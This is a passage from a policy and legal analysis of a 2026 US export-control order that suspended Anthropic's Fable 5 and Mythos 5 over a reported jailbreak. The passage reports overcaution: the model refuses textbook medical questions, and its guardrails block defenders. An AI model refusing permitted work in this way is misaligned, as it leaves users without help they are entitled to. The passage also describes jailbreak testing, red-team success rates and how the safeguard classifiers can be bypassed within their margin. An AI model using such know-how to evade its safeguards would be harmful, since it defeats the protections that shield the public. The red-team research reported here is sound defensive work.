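Most of the disagreement about a shutdown concerns facts. The protection argument needs five premises:

1. The jailbreak lets attackers do something harmful that they could not already do with other tools. This is a factual claim, and testers can check it.
2. Attackers will use it before the developer can fix the fault with the model still running. This is factual too, but much of the evidence about attackers is secret.
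3. The developer will not act quickly enough without an order. Officials have to predict this, though the developer's conduct provides evidence.
4. Withdrawing the model will prevent a substantial share of the harm. This is factual, and it depends on what attackers do instead.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the loss to users and defenders. The size of each is a matter of fact. How to weigh a stolen medical record against a day's lost work is a value judgement.

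The consolidation argument has five premises of its own:

1. Officials gain a power over AI releases that they previously lacked or had never used. This is factual, although lawyers may dispute what the law already allowed.
2. They keep that power after the danger has passed. This is factual, but nobody can confirm it until later.
3. Courts, legislators and published rules do little to limit the power. This is factual.
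4. A narrower measure would have protected the public about as well. This is a factual claim about something that did not happen, so it is hard to prove.
5. Power held on these terms does more harm than good. This is partly a value judgement.

Well-meaning officials can satisfy every premise of the consolidation argument, because none of them concerns motive.

The danger a jailbreak adds is its marginal risk, which depends on what the model is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a method for open-weight models that also works for hosted ones. An analyst names a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and then considers what the model adds. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies this idea to hacking by dividing an attack into seven steps and examining how AI affects each. It analyses defence in a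 similar way.

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer, because a frontier model may add a good deal of danger compared with a search engine but almost none compared with its closest competitor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk and compares AI models with earlier technologies such as search engines. Under its safety framework, Microsoft also considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including open-weight models.

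*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for making its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If every developer reasoned this way, each risky release would make the next one look acceptable. This is a good argument for one safety standard across the industry, but it does not justify suspending a single model while equivalent ones stay on sale, because attackers could switch to those.

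### Punishment, foreign rivalry and competitors

Officials may shut down a model for reasons other than protecting the public or gaining lasting authority. They may want to punish a particular company, and Anthropic's earlier conflict with the administration makes that a possible motive in June. Officials with this motive would leave equally risky products from friendlier companies alone, and would relent after concessions unrelated to the fault. They might not want a general power. But unequal treatment by itself is weak evidence of a wish to punish, because a regulator who receives one report will start with the product it concerns.

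Another possible aim is to deny a capable model to foreign states, a common purpose of export controls. Officials with this aim would restrict access by nationality or destination, preserve domestic access where they could, and care little whether the developer fixed the jailbreak. The terms of the June order fit this aim, but Fable 5's worldwide return without announced nationality checks is hard to reconcile with it.

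Competitors could also have pressed for the order, as railways pressed for limits on trucks. If so, the companies that complained would probably have stood to gain customers, and officials would probably have relied on their evidence without much testing. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it develops its own models but had also invested in Anthropic and was reselling Anthropic's models.

These causes can operate together. An official may sincerely fear an attack, dislike the company and welcome the extra authority.

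### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a suspension can be right at first and wrong a few days later. All the numbers below are invented, and none is an estimate for a real model. A suspension is worth ordering when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something new, H is the daily harm if it does, and e is the share of that harm the order would prevent. C is the daily harm to users and defenders from losing the model.

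Suppose officials hear of a jailbreak on Monday. They estimate a 30 percent chance (p) that it adds to what attackers can already do, in which case it would cause $100 million of harm a day (H). They expect a suspension to cost $8 million a day (C) and to prevent half the harm, because some attackers have already saved what they need. The suspension would prevent an expected $15 million of harm a day, for a net gain of $7 million, so officials should suspend the model even though the jailbreak probably adds nothing.

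By Thursday, testers have reproduced most of the results with free tools, and p falls to 10 percent, below the break-even value of 16 percent. The suspension now prevents an expected $5 million of harm a day but still costs $8 million a day, so another ten days would produce an expected net loss of $30 million. Monday's decision was reasonable given what officials knew then, but they should now restore access.

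| Invented situation | p | H per day | e | C per day | Expected harm prevented per day | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before tests | 0.3 | $100m | 0.5 | $8m | $15m | Yes |
| Thursday, after tests | 0.1 | $100m | 0.5 | $8m | $5m | No |
| Monday, if most attackers have saved what they need | 0.3 | $100m | 0.1 | $8m | $3m | No |
| Thursday, if the possible harm is ten times larger | 0.1 | $1,000m | 0.5 | $8m | $50m | Yes |

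The last row shows a weakness in the method, which is that officials can justify almost any suspension by asserting a very large H without evidence. If H were $10 billion a day, a 0.16 percent chance of added danger would be enough to justify one. Secret estimates of harm therefore deserve extra scrutiny, although a real catastrophe would also produce a large H.

A suspension can also pass the test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the developer could install a new classifier on Monday that prevented 40 percent of the harm and cost users only $1 million a day in blocked work. The classifier would prevent an expected $12 million of harm, for a net gain of $11 million, compared with $7 million from the suspension.

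The calculation works only if officials revise p when new evidence arrives. They may be reluctant, because admitting that the danger was small can make a reasonable order look foolish. They should also revise C, which may fall as users switch to other models or rise as defenders leave more flaws unrepaired.

### Where the two explanations differ

The protection and consolidation explanations lead to different expectations on five points:

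- Added danger: If officials acted to protect the public, tests should show that the jailbreak unlocked harmful abilities unavailable elsewhere, or officials should have had good reason to think so at the time. If they mainly wanted authority, the added danger could be slight and they would have little interest in measuring it.
- Legal fit: Protective officials would choose a law suited to the danger and give reasons that others could examine. Officials seeking authority would favour a broad or strained reading of the law, with few chances of appeal. Haste can also produce a poor fit, so it matters whether they moved to a better legal basis once they had time.
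- Equal treatment: A protective government would apply one standard to every model with a comparable fault. A government consolidating its authority might restrict many companies too, but it would decide case by case and avoid committing itself to a published standard.
- Effect: A protective order should make attacks harder by more than it weakens defence, and should end soon after a fix or after evidence that the danger was small. Under the consolidation explanation, the order could continue whatever the tests found, and its end would depend on promises about future models.
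- Persistence of powers: After a protective suspension, the emergency power should lapse or pass into published rules that courts can review. If officials were consolidating authority, they would keep the power to act again at their own discretion and use it later on weaker evidence. Developers would begin asking permission to release models even where no law required it.

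## Technical tests of how dangerous the reported bypass was

### Other models found the same flaws

The danger added by the bypass in Amazon's report depends on how obscure the software flaws Fable 5 identified were and whether other tools could also find them and write the one exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in her firm's paper, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, someone already knew about every flaw Fable 5 found. Anthropic described the flaws it had seen demonstrated by 12 June as few, minor and relatively simple.

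Over the next two weeks, Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same things.

| Result in Amazon's report | Other models that Anthropic says could match it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the flaws | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and others it did not name |
| Demonstrating the one exploit | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

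Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so no government could have withdrawn it. If the comparison is right, the reported findings added almost no risk, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June could have got the same results from a model that was still available.

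Anthropic ran this comparison in its own defence and published the list of models without success rates, numbers of attempts or costs. One model may have found a flaw on the first try and another on the thirtieth. Simple flaws also do little to distinguish strong models from weak ones, because both can find them. The comparison is good evidence that the findings were commonplace, but weaker evidence about what the same technique would have produced on harder code.

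Dozens of security practitioners supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings, and named several of the models on Anthropic's list. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter therefore reflects their long experience with such models rather than a second test.

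### What the safeguards were holding back

The underlying model's abilities gave the government a stronger argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both versions, reports tests of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Opus 4.8 is the natural comparison because it was already on general sale and answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

| Task | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
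|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw and crash the program, without hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Go on to gain some control over the program's memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Build a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 have similar ability to find flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at turning them into attacks. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 often got partway but seldom finished. Most of what Amazon reported was flaw-finding, where Mythos 5 has the smallest advantage. Its advantage is largest in writing exploits, but the single exploit Amazon reported was evidently easy enough for Haiku 4.5.

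These figures overstate what an attacker could do to a real browser, because the testers removed the sandbox that normally contains a successful attack. The UK's AI Security Institute was more cautious after testing early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed an attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It did not complete an attack on a version of that network with basic defences, or on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small, weakly secured business network once inside it, but the simulations had no human defenders.

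Officials had reason to treat a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than the same flaw in a weaker model, because a bypass that switched off the cybersecurity safeguards completely would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. No public account of Amazon's technique includes evidence that it did this, and Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

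### Testing before the launch

During the thousands of hours of testing before launch, Anthropic asked outside testers to get Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, to complete a whole set of realistic criminal tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that older models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards worked, not that the model lacked skill.

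A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also cited an unnamed partner that sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

The British testers got further with their own methods. According to the findings they allowed Anthropic to print in the system card, they developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long attack. They were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale, and they warned against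 comparing its safeguards with those of other models by the hours spent.

Anthropic published those results on 9 June, three days before the order. They describe a more worrying bypass than the one in Amazon's report, because the British jailbreak worked on openly offensive requests. This supports the government's argument that Fable 5's safeguards were vulnerable. It also makes it harder to explain why Amazon's milder findings would cause an emergency on 12 June, unless officials had not taken in the British results or had learned something else in the meantime.

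Anthropic said it wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, long enough for monitoring to catch the attacker. The British testers had partial success in about that time. In ExploitBench, a separate test in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. They did so after 27 exchanges on average, so the model had often done some of the work before it was blocked.

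The results of the US government's testing are not public, apart from Anthropic's summary of CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards. Even if that summary is accurate, the finding concerns how hard the safeguards are to break, not how much damage a rare success could do. An official worried about Mythos-level hacking could accept it and still want the model withdrawn.

### Why a request can pass the filter without being dangerous

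Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A simple detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. When it detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, and the results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. Neither stage can detect the user's intentions, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it.

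As a hypothetical example, suppose the filter scored each request's danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests nearly always scored above 70. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 70, it would miss the occasional harmful one that scored 65. It could catch that request by blocking everything above 40, but it would also block a great many harmless ones. The band between 40 and 70 is the safety margin. Someone who disguises a request from this band and gets an answer has bypassed the filter, but has usually obtained something Anthropic would have allowed if it could have sorted the requests more accurately.

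Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and places Amazon's technique inside it. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the filter should and should not stop, divided into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the theft of data, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, breaking into systems and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Security professionals do this work too, but Fable 5 should refuse it until Anthropic can tell who they are.
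- Low-risk dual uses, including finding flaws that other tools can already find. The filter allows many of these requests and blocks many others as part of the margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple or known flaws, which it should block only by mistake.

The flaws that Fable 5 identified fit the low-risk class if Anthropic's model comparison is right. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and the list puts exploit development in the high-risk class without an exception for easy ones. One output in Amazon's report may therefore have gone beyond the safety margin under Anthropic's own later definitions, although it had little practical value to an attacker. Moussouris describes the code as scripts for testing repairs, which would make it ordinary defensive work, though the same script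 can sometimes also be used in an attack.

Independent evidence suggests that Fable 5's margins were wide, though this evidence concerns medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused textbook questions in anatomy and pharmacology, and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The study could not match these refusals to any safeguard Anthropic had described. But Anthropic had warned at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

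Anthropic later narrowed the cybersecurity margin for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. According to its system card, Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic evidently did believe that finding flaws was a low risk, as it had said, at least for a model without Mythos 5's other abilities.

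### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier, which has a block rate of over 99 percent, to stop what Amazon had found. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The company did not say how many extra false alarms the classifier raises.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. For example, a service might receive a million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers using the technique. If the new classifier stops 99 of those but also wrongly stops one extra harmless request in every 200, it interrupts about 5,000 harmless requests a day. These figures are invented, and the real balance could be better or worse.

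Anthropic's own evidence casts doubt on how much protection the fix provides. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could match both of Amazon's results. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the attacker loses little. The fix makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique would have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 might have outperformed Opus 4.8. It also gave officials a specific change to cite when they lifted the controls.

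Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The 99 percent figure is evidence against the first claim, but the extra false alarms support the second. Moussouris has since complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power while the bugs remain in the software.

A block rate of 99 percent per attempt also protects less against a patient attacker than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, Anthropic would probably notice. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes a rival set of cybersecurity models, reports that the models' developers tried to run 500 misuse tasks on Fable 5 for comparison, but Anthropic suspended their accounts so quickly that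 they had to leave Fable 5's score blank. An attacker can open new accounts, but each suspension slows them down and leaves a record.

### Whether one bypass foretells others

CyberScoop reported that the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. This limited inference is sound, because Amazon's technique took days to find, the British testers had needed hours, and a hostile intelligence service can hire equally skilled people.

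But the same reasoning applies to every other model on sale, and most of them have weaker safeguards. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Eleven worked on Fable 5, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. This result seems to conflict with the unnamed partner's finding that no public technique worked. One possible reason is that the partner asked only about cyberattacks, which Fable 5's strictest classifiers cover.

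*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used automated attacks covering a wide range of harmful subjects and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. In the two families of attack used on all the models, 2.72 percent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 5.76 percent against Opus 4.8. Part of the testing on Fable 5 was incomplete, so its true rate may be higher. A single persuasive message with no follow-up worked 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 3 percent on Opus 4.8.

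So Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than the model Anthropic left running. Officials could answer that a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been much worse, even if it was rarer, because without safeguards Fable 5 built working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. This is probably the best technical argument for treating Fable 5 differently from its competitors.

But it depends on a jailbreak that lasts. Serious exploitation took the model many exchanges, and in the public tests it answered single questions or completed a few steps before the safeguards intervened. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company also reviewed recent usage after a researcher separately claimed in public to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous material, and said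 that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5.

Later results are mixed. Anthropic tested Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. But the independent red-team study found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than either of the older models, with a success rate of 8.19 percent, and a single persuasive message worked almost as well on it as a long automated search. The study covered many subjects besides hacking, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic, but it does show that safeguards can get worse from one release to the next, which is a reason for governments to keep testing them.

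### Evidence that officials may have held

None of these tests includes whatever the government knew privately. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Kessler, the head of BIS, suggested in the testimony reported by S&P Global that the risk evaluation behind the order came from CAISI. If CAISI assessed the model before the order, its conclusion either differed from the praise Anthropic later relayed or concerned a different question.

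The government may well have been assessing something different from what the technical tests measured. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching a forbidden user. Such an assessment would consider who could obtain the models as well as what a jailbreak unlocked, and could draw on intelligence about particular groups. Press reports of suspected Chinese use suggest what that intelligence might have included.

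Neither Amazon's report nor any government analysis is public, so outsiders can't check whether Amazon tried harder targets, how often the technique failed, or whether the published summaries omit the most serious result. They also can't tell whether anybody used the technique in a real attack. Anthropic had some of the evidence needed to find out, because it keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. Under that policy, most records from the launch days were due for deletion in the second week of July. An outside audit of those records would have been the most direct test of the claim that attackers had already used the bypass.

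### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic drafted its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and officials could rate a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic sets a jailbreak's level by adding up its scores on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
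|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if Anthropic's model comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | Low to middling: several flaws, but no sign of other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Middling: the prompting was simple, but Moussouris describes several manual steps |
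| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | High, especially once the dispute had made it public |

The ratings in the last column are estimates based on the public accounts. The first rating, capability gain, matters most because a zero ends the scoring and makes the finding informational, the lowest level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

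On this scale, the June bypass did not justify an emergency response. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and had an interest in that result, and Amazon, whose report started the dispute, helped draft it. The criteria also cover what a jailbreak has unlocked so far, while officials seem to have worried about what it might unlock next. The draft partly addresses this by letting assessors raise a rating when a jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses or has no near-term fix. Moussouris argued for lifting the controls on the grounds that nobody could fix the behaviour, but under that rule her claim would be a reason to rate the bypass higher.

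If the capability gain were even one point, the other three scores would also count, and discoverability was already high. Testers could find out whether there is a gain by trying Amazon's technique, with the original classifiers in place, on code whose flaws Opus 4.8 cannot find. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has published such a test.

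## What the legal documents allowed

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it that exporting them now required a licence. He cited laws that Congress and the Commerce Department wrote mainly for shipments, files and technical drawings. Lawyers dispute whether those laws also cover a chatbot's reply to a foreigner, and no court has decided.

### Export controls and deemed exports

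The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these regulations cover nearly everything in the United States, as well as American-made items abroad, but an exporter needs a licence only when an action counts as an export or a similar transfer and a specific rule requires a licence for it.

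The regulations cover commodities, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. An American firm that emails those drawings to Shanghai has exported them in the ordinary sense. If it shows them to a Chinese engineer in Ohio, it has made a deemed export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The firm needs a licence to show the engineer the drawings if it would need one to send them to China.

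US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the order did not cover a French citizen on Anthropic's staff who had a green card. Anthropic and most news reports nevertheless described it as covering all foreign nationals.

### Letters to a single company

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The letters are private, and a broader public restriction often follows.

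A typical letter concerns a known product going to a suspect buyer. Lutnick's letter named the products but no buyer, and required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Just Security considered that breadth unprecedented, but not the use of a letter itself.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick cited a separate regulation for each kind of transfer the order covered. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, and the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a section of ECRA about emerging technology as authority for the order.

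### The military-intelligence regulation

BIS introduced its military-intelligence controls in January 2021. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" of any item the regulations cover if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries. These countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

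BIS can base its finding on a military-intelligence user, meaning any intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a listed country's armed forces, or on a military-intelligence use, which the regulation defines narrowly as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment for such a user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. He may not have needed to, if he feared that a service such as Russia's GRU would obtain them for any purpose. But § 744.22 does not cover criminals, and civilian spy agencies come under another section. It therefore addresses only part of the danger people were discussing in June, that anybody might use a jailbroken model to hack.

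The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the risk finding a factual basis in the public record. Semafor's report of suspected use by a Chinese-linked group would strengthen the finding if that group worked for China's armed forces.

The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Calling exports to anyone anywhere "specific" is also odd, although the government could answer that it had specified one exporter and two products. Its best argument would be the risk of diversion. A rule limited to Russian customers would stop few spies, because a GRU officer can open an account through a front company in Canada. That argument supports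 checks on all foreign customers, but it gives little reason to cut off foreign engineers Anthropic had hired, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

Lutnick's instructions on how to apply for a licence were also less useful to Anthropic than they seemed, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial. As written, the rule would have applied the same presumption to a request to serve a hospital in Toronto as to one to serve a Russian ministry.

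### The emerging-technology statute

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text published by FindLaw also allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export." Congress therefore expected the Commerce Secretary to impose some controls by letter.

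However, the section applies to technology that the government has already identified through a set process, led by the President with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

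There is no public record of officials taking Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through this process in the three days between the launch and the order. In the July testimony reported by S&P Global, Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. He argued that "is informed" letters do not need one. That argument works for § 744.22, under which BIS can act on its own finding of risk, but it is weaker for § 4817.

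The government could reply that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish months of consultation before imposing them. It might also argue that an earlier identification of some broad category of AI was enough, though published accounts of the letter mention no such identification. Either way, the government would still have to deal with another part of the section. When deciding how strict a control should be, the Secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, but Lutnick's order treated Britain the same as Russia.

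Because he cited both provisions, the licence requirement could have survived a defect in one of them. For example, if § 4817 failed for lack of process, § 744.22 might still have supported at least a narrower order.

### The rule the government had abandoned

Until 2025 the department was moving towards a published control on AI models. In January of that year BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of certain closed models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a presumption that BIS would deny every application. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it argued would have stifled innovation, and adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

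The Diffusion Rule had included a worldwide licence requirement for frontier AI before June 2026. But that rule applied to a model's files, and a developer could compare its training run with a published threshold before release, whereas Anthropic had no such threshold to consult.

Mayer Brown points to another published option. BIS has a temporary category for items it has not finished classifying, and could use it to announce the technical features that would make a model subject to control. Officials would first have to decide on those features. They could hardly have done that in a day, but could have started during the 18 days the controls lasted. Instead, Lutnick changed the terms in further letters to Anthropic.

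### Has anything been exported?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a payroll program. The programmer receives advice and corrected code, but the model stays in the data centre. Lutnick's order applies only if part of this exchange counts as exporting the model.

| What might be exported | Does it reach the user? | Main legal difficulty | Who a control would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
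| The model's weights | No | None for the files themselves, but users never receive them | Foreign staff who work with the files |
| Individual answers | Yes | Most answers are not controlled technology | Users who ask for dangerous help |
| Access to the running model | Only as answers | BIS has treated the remote use of software as no export of software | Every foreign user |

#### The files

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the order's legal authority plausible. He was writing three days after Anthropic received the order, before its text was public. He thought export control applied most clearly to the weights, since they are the technology itself. A control on the weights would have affected not the programmer in Toronto but Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers best placed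 to fix the jailbreak.

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean the model files or the service. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes a post by Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept both models running for everybody as long as it kept the weights from foreign staff, though few companies would risk prosecution to test that reading.

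The department evidently read its own letter more broadly. The exemption of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, covered exports of Mythos 5 to the approved organisations. Those organisations wanted to use the model, not to obtain its weights, so the exemption makes sense only if the department regarded providing access as exporting.

#### The answers

Rozenshtein's more inventive argument is about what the model writes. If technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include software for cyberattacks, then an answer explaining how to build such software may itself be technology, and Anthropic would be exporting it by sending the answer abroad. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* also counts "oral or written exchanges" of technology with a foreign person as a release, and a chatbot's reply fits that description fairly well.

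This argument gets some support from a sentence that critics of the order tend to overlook. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS told a company that letting foreigners use a program over the internet involved no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS did not explain what it meant, but the remark at least leaves room for treating some of a hosted program's output as controlled.

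Most of the models' answers, such as corrected payroll code or a lease summary, contain no controlled technology. A Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that the models would help somebody build. The essay also argues that officials cannot restrict answers a model has not yet written, because BIS does not treat potential access to technology as a release.

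Rozenshtein noted that this theory justified a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question therefore depends on how well the filters worked. If they worked, Anthropic was exporting little or no controlled technology. If they failed badly, officials had a reason to stop everything until the company repaired them. Of the three theories, only this one makes the jailbreak legally important. It also fits how the dispute ended, with Anthropic adding a classifier and the department lifting the controls. But Lutnick did not put the theory in his letter.

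#### Access to the running model

The order's practical effect depended on treating access itself as an export. Its critics have a stronger argument on this point, because BIS had for years told cloud companies something close to the opposite.

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the bureau concluded that the regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology (BIS, 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A 2011 opinion concerned foreign technicians who maintain a cloud network. The 2014 opinion dealt with finished programs that customers use without downloading, which are closer to a hosted AI model. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) credits that opinion with letting online software grow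 quickly without each customer's visit becoming a potential export.

The Harvard Law Review essay bases its argument on the definition of "release". Under § 734.15, a foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. When BIS adopted that definition in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item was not necessarily enough. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a legal summary of the 2016 changes, also says that theoretical or potential access does not count unless the inspection reveals something. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, design or source code, and the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply as releasing them.

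The essay's second comparison is with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can sometimes recover the human-readable source code from it, with difficulty, but BIS still excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if BIS tolerates that risk, it can hardly treat a chat with a model as a release just because someone might extract the model's abilities by asking enough questions.

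That kind of extraction is distillation, and it is probably the government's best argument about access. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The comparison with object code is inexact, because someone who reverse-engineers a program recovers something like the original, while someone who distils a model trains a different one and never learns the original weights. If the law is about revealing a particular technology, distillation is a weaker case for control than reverse engineering. That difference would matter less to officials concerned with what a rival laboratory can do afterwards.

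The object-code exclusion also applies only to foreigners inside the United States. For the programmer in Toronto, the government would have to show an "actual shipment or transmission" of the model out of the country. The essay's argument about release applies less directly to that question. The cloud opinions are more helpful to a user abroad because they concern people who reach American servers from other countries.

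Those opinions bind the government less firmly than a statute would. BIS regulations state that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the rules. Latham & Watkins stress that the opinions depend on their facts, and some of the facts differ in Anthropic's case. The 2009 customers ran their own programs, which the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the program and can monitor its use.

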